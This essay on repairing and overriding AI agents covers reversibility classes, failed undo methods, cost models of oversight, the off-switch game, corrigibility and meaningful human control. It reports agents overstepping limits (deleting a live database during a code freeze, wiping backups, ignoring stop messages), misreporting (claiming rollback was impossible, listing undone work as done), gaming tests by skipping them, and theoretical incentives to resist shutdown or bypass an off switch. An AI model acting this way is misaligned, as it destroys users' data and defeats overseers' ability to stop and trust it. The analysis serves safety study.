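Nobody can undo a car crash, but software often keeps copies of what it changes, so people have better reason to expect that they can repair an AI agent's mistakes. How much they can repair depends on the action. Suppose the office manager catches nine in ten of her agent's serious mistakes, but half of all its serious mistakes, such as sent emails, can't be repaired. Her expected loss is then £27.50 a batch, rather than the £5 she was counting on.

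### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi propose a classification with five levels, from R0 to R4. The examples in the table are tools they tested. Some belong to Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of code.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act |
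| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Committing a change in Git | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the list of changes chosen for the next Git commit | Ask every time |
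| R4, irreversible | No step can recall the action or make up for it | Overwriting rows in a database | Never act without explicit approval |

In the manager's mailbox, reading a message would be R0 and archiving one would be R1. Booking a meeting room with a fixed cancellation fee would be R2, giving a colleague access to the mailbox would be R3, and emailing the supplier would be R4.

The classes don't measure how much harm an action does. Thanking the wrong supplier by email is irreversible but trivial, while a mistaken payment that the bank refunds a week later could leave the company unable to pay wages in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want companies to use the classes alongside limits based on severity.

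### Checking an action before it runs

In their system, a classifier assigns each action's class and a gate determines whether to prompt the user. The classifier looks up the tool in a registry of 536 tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting them to other software. It starts from the tool's broadest effect and lowers the class only if the details of the request match a rule for a safer use. An unknown tool counts as R4. By default, the gate prompts the user about R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves the rest to the user's existing permission settings.

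An agent's edit to a private file can be put in a lower class, R1, if the company's software confirms that it has saved a copy of the file's earlier contents. If the copy fails, the edit keeps its higher class. The classifier doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete, so a company with a faulty backup could get the R1 label and still be unable to restore the file.

Once an agent has read data, the gate can also classify sending anything to a destination outside an approved list as R4, because the agent might be passing on what it read.

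Waghmare and Sufi applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attacker succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The gate would have prompted a question about that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. The whole difference came from treating fetched web pages as a possible route for leaks.

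The gate would also have triggered 1,904 approval requests during 1,209 harmless runs, or about one for every five calls. Nobody answered these requests, because the runs were recordings. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a gate that triggers a request for every attack could still let many through.

The labels are uncertain too. Sufi, a co-author, reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model had suggested. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. This is a weak check, but it gives some reason to think the registry makes recovery look easier than it is.

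### When undo removes the wrong thing

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether simple ways of undoing an action work. In one test, an agent edited a text file and then someone else edited it. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the later work in all eight cases. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict for someone to resolve.

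In Git, the test's undo command moved the project back by one commit. If a contributor had committed something after the agent, the command removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file stayed on the disk but was no longer in the project's current history. A check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

In the database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a technician who checked only for that original state would have called the deletion a success.

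Recovery can also depend on details most users never think about. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, text typed into a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. They lost unsaved text from an editor with formatting in all three browsers. They controlled the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not explain why Safari differed. Still, a manager who once got a draft back by reopening a tab could easily expect it to work everywhere.

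The researchers used small artificial files and chose cases likely to expose problems. Their results show ways that undo can fail, but not how often it does.

### Why deleting a message may not help

Suppose the agent announces on the company's public page that the office will be shut next week, and the manager deletes the post ten minutes later. She is right to delete it quickly, because that stops new readers from seeing it. But a customer who has already read it may have cancelled an order, and someone else may have taken a screenshot. She usually can't find out who read the post, so she can't send them all a correction.

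For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate message to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored copy. They are less strict about notifications that a tool sends as a side effect, which they class by whether someone can restore what the tool changed. Moving a meeting might therefore count as restorable even though the calendar has emailed every guest. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a reviewer who counts such notifications could reasonably choose a higher class. The stricter reading seems better for the manager, since a guest may have rebooked a train because of the email, whether or not the agent sent it deliberately.

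### Limiting, stopping and reversing

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied what people could do in 695 documented incidents. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, for 98 named agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, it had caused no actual failure or harm, or the trouble had not arisen between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

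The search missed some incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests that more than 200 are missing in all. None of the 23 required a new category.

Four of the taxonomy's 12 kinds of failure are directly relevant to correction. The last column counts incidents in which the agent worked alone between points of human involvement.

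| Failure | All incidents | Agent working by itself |
|---|---|---|
| People could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| People could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| People could not undo the action or get a remedy | 42 | 20 |

An incident can appear in more than one row. The definition of an agent is broad enough that the collection includes conversations with chatbots. The counts also don't measure what share of mistakes people can repair, because the news rarely covers a mistake that someone fixes quietly, such as by restoring a file from a backup.

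Wang and colleagues conclude that users need ways to limit what an agent will do, stop it while it is working and reverse what it has done. In the incidents they studied, people could often only let the agent run or switch it off. They also argue that an operation can be undone only if it was designed to keep what is needed to reverse it. Google's Antigravity agent, for example, was clearing one project's cache when it deleted an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Letting the agent remove files only by moving them to the recycle bin would have helped, but adding an undo button afterwards would not have.

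Their rule is slightly too strict, because a copy sometimes survives by luck. If the agent permanently deletes the manager's signed contract, the other party may still have one. But she would need that party's help, which she could not rely on.

### The database that could be restored

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a freeze on changes to the code, but the agent ran commands anyway and deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

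Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, and the agent's output wrongly stated that a rollback would not work. In a 19 July post included in an AI Incident Database report, he wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible but "the rollback did work". Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually.

Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, already described a rollback that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint. The rollback covers database changes, but it also discards everything done after the checkpoint.

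For a while, Lemkin was too pessimistic about whether the agent's mistake could be corrected. If he had accepted the agent's answer that it couldn't, he might have spent weeks rebuilding a database that he could have restored. He later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes including automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent only plans. Separating the databases limits the damage even when an agent ignores its instructions. Wang and colleagues note that the freeze was only an instruction in a prompt. It had the same weakness as Yue's approval rule.

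### Nine seconds

A backup gives little protection if the agent can delete it too. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent running in Cursor, a coding program, was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS. It used an access token that was issued for managing internet domains but also let its holder destroy live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and every backup stored at the same level.

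Nobody could have read and stopped the command in that time, so any recovery had to come from copies that the token could not access. A company that keeps its backups under the same credentials as its data has a single point of failure, however many copies it makes.

### A stop command with an extra word

Summer Yue had more time to act than PocketOS, but OpenClaw kept going when she messaged it to stop. By Willison's description of her screenshot, the agent's commands included a comment to keep looping until it had cleared everything old, so she could lose more messages every minute it kept running.

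PC Gamer quotes a reply to Yue claiming that OpenClaw aborts its task when it receives the word "stop" by itself, and that a user with several tasks queued should repeat the word. Yue had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", so if the reply is right, the extra words kept her from triggering the stop control. PC Gamer found it odd that she never tried the single word, and raised the possibility that the story was not real. But people in a hurry don't choose their words carefully, and a stop control that fails when someone adds the product's name is poorly suited to emergencies.

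It is also unclear how much mail Yue lost for good. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. But a comment in the commands Willison describes refers to trashing old messages, and many mail services let people restore messages from the trash for a time. Yue needed both a way to stop the agent and a way to restore her mail, and a trash folder that kept the deleted messages could have undone much of the damage from the failed attempt to stop it.

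### Repairing the work and delegating again

Most failures are less dramatic than these. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified in them 23 ways agents depart from what users expect. In July and August 2026, they showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users. Each person rated five kinds of failure on five-point scales and described how they would repair the damage and change their habits.

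One participant's agent had changed more than it was asked to, so the participant used Git to list the changes, discarded them all and redid the intended fix by hand. Another participant stopped an agent that was over-complicating a design and left its work out of the project. They rated the failures as slightly serious and not at all serious, respectively, and both were likely to delegate again.

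The ratings followed the same pattern. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate in future.

Mittal and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to one they have lived through, and that experienced users know practical repairs. This would be reasonable if the repairs work. But two other explanations are possible. All the participants used agents regularly, so the study probably left out people who had given up after a bad experience. And people can report only the failures they noticed. A developer who has caught and reversed ten unwanted changes may conclude that such changes are easy to catch, without knowing that three others are still in the code.

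The failures people considered most serious also tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. They rated bypassing a security control among the worst for both seriousness and difficulty of noticing, and it discouraged delegation more than other failures did. They rated misstating which tools the agent has as the least serious failure. That rating looks too low after the Replit incident, in which a false statement about rollback nearly kept the owner from recovering his database.

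For the longer term, people most often proposed changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the suggested measures. Other measures included checking the work themselves and restricting the agent's permissions. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards new instructions and more checking. New instructions are quick to write and may prevent many ordinary mistakes. But Lemkin and Yue had both given clear instructions before their agents started deleting things, so restricting permissions may be the better way to prevent permanent deletions.

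### Can the agent repair its own errors?

An agent has to find an error before it can correct it, and it may miss the error if it only rereads its own account of what it did. Mittal and colleagues analysed Reddit posts containing 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 679 of these, the agent had reported an action that it never took. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although its report listed the file as done. The agent could have found this error by opening the file, but not by rereading its report.

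Feedback from outside the model, such as a test, a database query or an error message, can supply information that the agent's own account lacks. In the Replit case, trying the rollback showed that the agent had been wrong about it. But a test helps only if it covers the error and the agent cannot get round it. One user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent made by Lovable, a website-building company, wrote a login check backwards, so that the check blocked the people it should have let in. No step in building or publishing caught the error, and more than 170 applications were published with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

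Even an agent whose output acknowledges an error may be unable to correct it. A Cursor user reported that an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times while it was stuck in a loop. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse this, it could not, because it was able to remove people from the list but not to restore them.

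These cases provide little evidence of how often agents correct themselves successfully, because people post about the file that an agent forgot and seldom about an error that it fixed before they saw it. To measure this fairly, researchers would plant errors in agents' work, give some agents access to tests and others only their own output, and count both the errors the agents repaired and the correct work they spoiled. The researchers would also have to inspect the files directly. If the manager asks her agent to restore the signed contract, she should open the document herself, because the agent could report that it had restored the contract even if it hadn't.

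## How much is the power to override worth?

An override is worth the harm it prevents, minus the attention and repairs it requires. A simple model with illustrative figures shows how much of that value depends on the person who holds the override.

Suppose the manager lets her agent pay supplier invoices of £10,000 each, and one payment in a hundred goes to the wrong account. If nobody corrects a wrong payment, the company loses the whole amount. If she notices it and the bank recalls the money before the recipient withdraws it, the mistake costs only £100 in fees and staff time.

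The earlier formula, pL(1 − cr), ignored the cost of repairs and combined noticing and acting in a single chance. From here on, c is the corrected share, meaning the share of mistakes that someone puts right, and it takes the place of cr:

c = chance of noticing × chance of acting in time × chance that the repair works

expected loss = p[(1 − c)L + ck]

Here the error rate p is 0.01, the full loss L is £10,000 and the cost of a repair k is £100. If all three chances are 0.9, the chance c that an error is corrected is 0.729, and the expected loss is 0.01 × (0.271 × £10,000 + 0.729 × £100), or about £28 a payment. If the manager trusts the bank's recall so much that she notices only four wrong payments in ten, the expected loss rises to about £68.

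| Situation | Noticing | Acting in time | Repair works | Corrected share | Expected loss per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrects anything | 0 | – | – | 0 | £100 |
| Close attention | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 | £28 |
| Trust in repair lowers attention | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.324 | £68 |
| Low attention, perfect tools | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | £60 |
| Close attention, weak recall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 | £60 |
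| Half attention, good recall | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.405 | £60 |
| Half attention, weak recall | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | £78 |

The chances of noticing a mistake, stopping the system and recovering the money multiply. A manager who notices four mistakes in ten would therefore still lose £60 a payment on average, even if the stop control never failed and the bank could recall every payment.

The last three rows show how much carelessness a real improvement can offset. If the bank's recall starts working nine times in ten instead of five, the manager's chance of noticing an error can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without leaving her worse off. If she wrongly believes that the recall has improved, the same fall costs her another £18 a payment.

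Each chance in the formula must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If a manager finds every wrong payment, but only on Friday, her chance of acting in time may be close to zero. MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of research on detecting failures, describes a similar scheme by Curry and Gai (1976), who divided the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. They held that operators make errors at any of these stages when their understanding of the system doesn't match reality. So one false belief can lower several chances at once. A manager who thinks the bank can recall a payment at any time may check less often and wait longer to call.

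### When checking less makes sense

Close attention is worth p × (the rise in c) × (L − k). For the payments, that is 0.01 × 0.405 × £9,900, or about £40 each, far more than a few minutes of careful reading would cost. Suppose the agent also archives messages and misfiles one in a hundred. A misfiled message costs £20 in delay and searching if it turns up late, and £1 if she finds it at once. With the same probabilities, close attention is worth about 8p a message. If her time costs £20 an hour, 8p covers 14 seconds of it, so she is right to skim.

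Checking less makes sense when a mistake does little harm even if she finds it late or by accident, as with the misfiled message. It isn't enough that mistakes are easy to fix, because that makes noticing them slightly more valuable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly proposes letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and keeping human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, that reach outsiders, or in which the system has low confidence.

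*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, shallow review becomes rational even for a reviewer who intends to be careful. It is rational given what she believes, but the consequences can feel remote either because they are unlikely or because nobody has told her about them. The same work describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

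A reviewer's attention is also limited, so checking one action can mean neglecting another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for a coding agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers five hundred. The second provides more oversight but leads to a worse outcome, because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. These results come from modelling rather than experiments with people, though the testers who refused fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions are consistent with the results.

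*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model of how many actions to review. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise to review nothing. Errors spread when later actions build on unchecked earlier ones, as when an agent saves the wrong bank details and reuses them. It can then be best to review only some actions. The ideal share of unreviewed actions is (v − h)/(2βh), where v is the cost of a review, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β how strongly errors spread. In the worked example, h is a third of v, and the best policy is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed.

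The all-or-nothing rule holds only if a review removes all the harm. If reviewers catch a share q of harmful actions, a review reduces the expected harm h by only qh. Anthropic measured q at 13.6%, and at that rate the expected harm would have to be more than seven times the cost of a review for the review to be worthwhile.

### The off-switch game

Like the earlier formula, the payment model leaves out good actions that a person wrongly stops. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which analyzes whether a person or a machine should detect failures, accounts for such errors by requiring the miss and false alarm rates for both the person and the machine.

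The best-known model of the value of asking a person looks at it from the machine's side. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagined a robot that can disable its own off switch, and worked out when it would have an incentive to leave the switch alone. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It has one possible action, which is worth U to her. U may be positive or negative, and she knows which. The robot can:

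- act at once without giving her a chance to stop it, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and defer to her, which yields U if she allows it and 0 if she switches the robot off.

Without her help, the robot's best option is worth the larger of E[U] and 0, where E[U] is the average value of the action given what the robot knows. If she is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

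E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 9, because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. The gain of 5 is the expected harm she prevents.

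Her decision is valuable because it carries information about U. If a coin toss decided whether the action went ahead, deferring would be worth only 2, half the value of acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same distinction between a person pressing the switch and lightning hitting the robot.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes, so the next table keeps the same action but adds reviewers who wrongly refuse 3% of good actions. They catch bad actions at the same rates as Anthropic's testers, overall and late in a session. The 3% is a guess based on how often ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind.

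| What the robot does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Acts at once | 4 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 9 |
| Defers to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions | 4.41 |
| Defers to a reviewer who catches 5% of bad actions | 3.98 |

For the better reviewer, the good actions she allows add 0.9 × 0.97 × 10 = 8.73, and the bad ones she misses subtract 0.1 × 0.864 × 50 = 4.32. The result is 0.41 better than acting at once, about a twelfth of the improvement a perfect judge would make. If reading a request loses more than 0.41 in value, it isn't worth asking her. The other reviewer makes the result slightly worse than acting at once.

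For this action, a reviewer helps only if she is more than 1.8 times as likely to refuse a bad action as a good one.

If the bad outcome is worth −500 instead of −50, acting at once is worth −41, so the robot should switch itself off unless a person can help. A perfect judge would still make the action worth 9, but with the reviewer who catches 13.6% of bad actions, it is worth about −34. She would have to catch about 83% of them before it made sense to use the robot. Someone who assumes a perfect judge will therefore go ahead with a plan that a real reviewer cannot make safe. Here, false confidence in the override does more damage than having no override, because without one the sensible choice would be to leave the robot off.

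A weak reviewer also undermines the argument that a machine will leave its off switch alone. In the original example, a robot built to maximise the person's benefit would have an incentive to bypass her if it accurately estimated her 5% catch rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this for some cases. They consider it irresponsible to give a toddler an off switch for a self-driving car that is taking the child to preschool alone.

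They also analysed a "noisily rational" person, who sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should defer if Δ is positive. It has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, or when the person responds more sharply to the action's value. It has less reason to defer when she often overrules it, especially if its best guess is far from zero. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with an imperfectly rational person, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

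The noisy person in this model makes most of her mistakes when little depends on them. That seems to overestimate real reviewers, such as Anthropic's testers. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Corrigibility

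In the off-switch game, the robot leaves its switch alone because doing so serves its goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted something more dependable. They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have an incentive to resist. A corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't deceive or manipulate them, and it repairs or reports broken safety measures. When it modifies itself or builds new systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

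An agent that maximises some score can have an incentive to resist override even without an instinct for survival, because it will usually score less if someone turns it off or changes what it is trying to maximise. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test of whether AI models resist shutdown, cites a study that found such resistance in some frontier models that had unfinished tasks.

Soares and colleagues show that it is hard to decide how many points an agent should earn for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose the agent expects 10 points for finishing its task. If shutting down earns 2, the agent has an incentive to keep people from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 20, it has an incentive to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. If both earn 10, it has no reason to prefer either, but also no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues found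 no solution that met all their requirements.

A rule against an agent causing its own shutdown may also be too strict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule because people might want an agent to encourage shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

### A mistake in the machine's goals

Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about human preferences would make a system corrigible. If programmers make a mistake in specifying how the system should learn those preferences, it may resist their attempts to fix the mistake. In their example, a system meant to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. It would learn from people's reactions, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

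Carey (2017) makes the point with a numerical example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with her. In the example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. In one machine in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. The result is −50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases yield at most 2 each, so the average is negative however well the person gives instructions.

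Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. A faulty machine calculates that carrying on is worth 54 and stopping is worth 0, so it carries on. If programmers instead hard-code the machine to stop on command, the person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. This policy yields 1 with a working machine and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

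Hard-coding fails in turn if the machine can avoid the point at which the command takes effect. Carey also tried making the machine indifferent to shutdown, but this failed if avoiding the button gave the machine even a trivial advantage, such as being able to reuse the button's hardware. He recommended a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system contains large errors. He thought such a system could feasibly be described, but he didn't build one. The main difficulty is that the machine must also have no incentive to remove or damage the module.

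Summer Yue's inbox shows the practical difference: her messages telling OpenClaw to stop depended on the misbehaving software's cooperation, but killing its processes didn't.

### When each side has information the other lacks

The person in the original off-switch game has all the information she needs to judge the action, which reviewers of AI agents rarely have. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the person and the machine different information, but keeps the person rational and gives both the same goal.

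In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the machine can see whether the code for the job was written for version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
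| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks without saying which code it has, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The code then runs only in the two version 2.0 cases, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 over all four cases. The pair do better if the machine runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The code then runs in every case except the one worth −5, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

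So a machine that shares the person's goal can have an incentive to act without asking, even though she is perfectly rational. By the numbers in the table, this arrangement is still the best available for her. Garber and colleagues warn, however, that such numbers may leave out things people care about, so an agent that bypasses its off switch to maximise them could still do harm.

The person in the example would do better if the machine could state which code it had. The person could then run only the two matching combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the machine can pass on everything it has observed, the person can make every decision and still achieve the best result. Permission prompts that show only a command convey much less than that.

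Garber and colleagues constructed cases in which, under the best joint strategy, the machine defers less often when the person has more information or when the machine can send a slightly longer message. The pair never does worse as a result, but a designer who expects better-informed people to make more of the decisions may be wrong. Nobody knows how common such cases are outside the constructed examples, and the model assumes that asking the person carries no penalty and that the two sides interact only once.

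### Asking again and again

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 essay by Freedman and Gleave, relaxes those assumptions. Suppose the robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. In the first round it proposes the bad action, and the person orders it to shut down. The robot can infer that the action was bad, but it has an incentive to stay on because it might find a better one in the remaining 99 rounds. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". If she still chooses "shut down", the robot can infer that it has nothing useful to offer.

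The same incentive could arise with the mailbox agent. If the manager can reject a deletion only by ending the whole session, her stop command could mean either that she dislikes one deletion or that she wants no more help. A separate button for each would remove the ambiguity, whether or not the agent has incentives like the robot's.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the theorem's view of learning. A machine might not value learning what people want, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn their actual preferences. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, consider whether systems that each accept oversight on their own would still accept it together. In their example, two nations each have a system designed to wait for human guidance. If either might act without consulting anyone, waiting could give the other an advantage,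 so both may act too soon.

Answering a robot's questions also takes time. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether to shut itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would hardly ever do anything its owner didn't want, but she would find it practically useless. They prefer a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. A poorly calibrated robot won't ask when it is confidently wrong, and an owner who relies on being asked will have less reason to check.

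## What must human control include to be meaningful, and who is blamed without it?

An override can prevent harm, but people also want a human in charge to answer for the harm that happens anyway. Suppose the office manager's employer puts her in charge of the mailbox agent and gives her a stop button. While she is reading one reply, the agent sends last year's price list to 300 customers in four seconds. The button works, and she would have pressed it if she had known. Her employer may still hold her responsible, arguing that she could have stopped the agent.

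Whether that is fair depends on how much control she really had. Human control is meaningful when people have real influence over a system's behaviour and can fairly be held responsible for it.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate about weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, summarise it as the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Opponents of these weapons feared that machines would fail to tell soldiers from civilians. Some thought it wrong in itself to let a machine decide whether a person dies. Opponents also feared a responsibility gap,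 in which a weapon does something that would be a war crime and nobody is responsible.

The phrase "meaningful human control" has an advantage over a human "in the loop" because it draws attention to how good the control is as well as whether a person is present. But many governments and researchers accepted the principle before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant, so engineers could not tell what to build.

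The term "meaningful human control" has since spread well beyond weapons. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) says it specifies the right kind of control to avoid responsibility gaps. The objection to machines that kill doesn't apply to a mailbox, but a responsibility gap can still occur there. If 300 customers receive the wrong prices, they will want to know who is answerable.

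### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted an account of meaningful human control that designers could use. They first explain why a person's presence isn't enough. She may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters most. She may know so little that she presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Or she may misjudge what the system can do.

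Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see that he ought to go outside and help a stranger, but his phobia keeps him from acting on that reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because he chose to rely on the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

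They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To test this, they borrow an idea from Nozick's theory of knowledge and ask what the system would do if the facts were different. For the mailbox agent, the test has two parts:

- If the manager still needed a message, the agent would keep it.
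- If she no longer needed it, the agent would clear it away.

An agent that deletes everything older than six months may do well for weeks on a test inbox where all the old messages are junk. It still fails the first part, because it would also delete an old signed contract. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

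The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The decision that makes someone responsible may come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of a crash, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

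Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. He should find out beforehand whether the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a collision he can no longer prevent. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so responsibility may trace back to them if they let him down. Designers also have a duty to enable users to check.

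The manager's stop button does little to meet either condition. She can't recognise the old price list and press the button within four seconds, so the button doesn't help the agent track her reasons. The agent acts just as it would if she were not there. It might still respond to the right reasons if someone had built in a check, such as a rule that holds back any message to more than ten people.

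Tracing depends on what she understood when she took charge of the agent. If her employer told her the button would let her catch mistakes, and she had no way to find out otherwise, responsibility lies with whoever decided a button was enough. If she knew the agent could send hundreds of emails in seconds and allowed bulk sending anyway, some of the responsibility is hers.

False confidence in an override can undermine tracing, which requires a person who properly understands the system. Someone who overestimates what her stop button can do lacks that understanding. In an office where everyone makes this mistake, there may be no one who meets the requirement.

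### Does anyone have to be able to step in?

On this account, people can have meaningful control over a system even if nobody can intervene while it acts. An airbag, for instance, inflates too quickly for anyone to approve it. But in nearly every crash it does what its designers and the people in the car want, and engineers who understand it can answer for its failures.

Others reject this view for weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite O'Connell and Asaro, who insist that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. But Roorda thinks NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks and choosing the means can preserve meaningful control.

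The disagreement depends largely on how well planners can foresee the situations a system will face. An airbag does one job in conditions that engineers can test. A weapon may reach its target just after a school bus has stopped beside it. Nobody planned for the bus, but a person deciding at that moment can respond to it if she has enough time and information. Human confirmation did not prevent Patriot crews from shooting down coalition aircraft in 2003, so requiring someone to approve each attack protects people only if that person can judge the attack.

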